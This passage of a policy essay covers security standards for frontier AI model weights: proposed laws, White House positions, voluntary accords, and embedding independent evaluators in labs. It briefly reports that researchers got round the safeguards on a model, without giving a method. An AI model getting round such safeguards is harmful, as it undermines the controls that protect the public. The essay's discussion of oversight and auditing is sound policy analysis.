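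Neuberger's *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a mandatory minimum security standard that would stop at least an OC4 attacker. The standard would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and the American government would contribute expertise and money. This would largely remove the competitive problem among American companies, because they would all slow down together. A company in another country could still gain on them.

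A legal minimum that high would be hard to write. RAND's experts disagreed about what SL4 and SL5 require, so a regulator who wrote the benchmark into law would be taking a side in an unsettled technical dispute. Reaching a level also means that a company could probably stop a certain kind of attacker, which an inspector can't observe directly. The law could instead require specific measures, such as a hardware cap on outgoing data, but companies might then neglect whatever it left out.

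Congress was also considering less demanding proposals. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would make companies publish safety frameworks and report on incidents and on risks from internal use, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. It would also create an emergency power to shut systems down and a new under secretary of commerce for AI security to enforce the law. But it would permanently override state laws, and nobody else could act if the under secretary chose not to. In Mowshowitz's reading, it does not require companies to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level.

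Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic who works for the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft would stop states from blocking dangerous uses of AI while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length and pointed to decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that senators were calling for action on AI at the end of November. Neuberger's remark a week later implies that no law yet required what she wanted.

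Trump's White House has opposed formal licences. Sriram Krishnan, its departing AI adviser, said in July that an agency requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would never exist under Trump, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2*. Krishnan was objecting to requiring permission to release a model. A rule on how companies store weights would not need to delay releases beyond the time spent meeting it, so one could accept his argument and still support minimum security standards.

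The administration has instead intervened case by case. The Commerce Department's June order, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers, followed reports that Amazon's researchers had got round the safeguards on Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials about this (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*). The order showed that the government can stop a frontier model within days. But it dealt with who may use a model, so a company that expects such orders has more reason to tighten its customer checks than to rebuild its data centres.

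Rosen puts more weight on government help. She wants the government to share classified assessments of the threat and its own security specialists. If an agency knows that a foreign service has compromised a certain maker of network equipment, a warning would keep a developer from buying four barriers that share this weakness and fail together. But the agency may hesitate, because a warning can reveal how it found out and because it may be using the same flaw against other countries. The slow security clearances that Thiergart described would also limit which engineers could act on the warning. Some companies may also not want officials close to their weights, since RAND found that a developer's own government is among the hardest attackers to resist.

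Voluntary agreements have moved faster than either. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported. The accord is not enforceable in court. Anthropic later remarked that "you can't do safety from second place", which Calvin quoted in his criticism. The remark is a fair explanation of why companies sign such agreements and then keep racing.

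The most concrete promise is to let independent evaluators work inside the labs. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI said it would match him, according to the news agency ANI. By mid-November OpenAI had evaluators whom Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded". In December Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, again backed access for evaluators, so that they could judge what the models can do and how well the safeguards work, ProtoThema reported. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's version would produce meaningful oversight.

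How much outsiders can learn about the security of a lab's weights depends on what the lab lets them do. Evaluators who study a model's behaviour need only a text interface, and would learn little about whether somebody could copy the weights. A security auditor would need permission to attempt the kind of test theft that RAND recommends, without warning the staff on duty. Because the auditor would also be another insider, the company should give the team a decoy file to take instead of the real weights.
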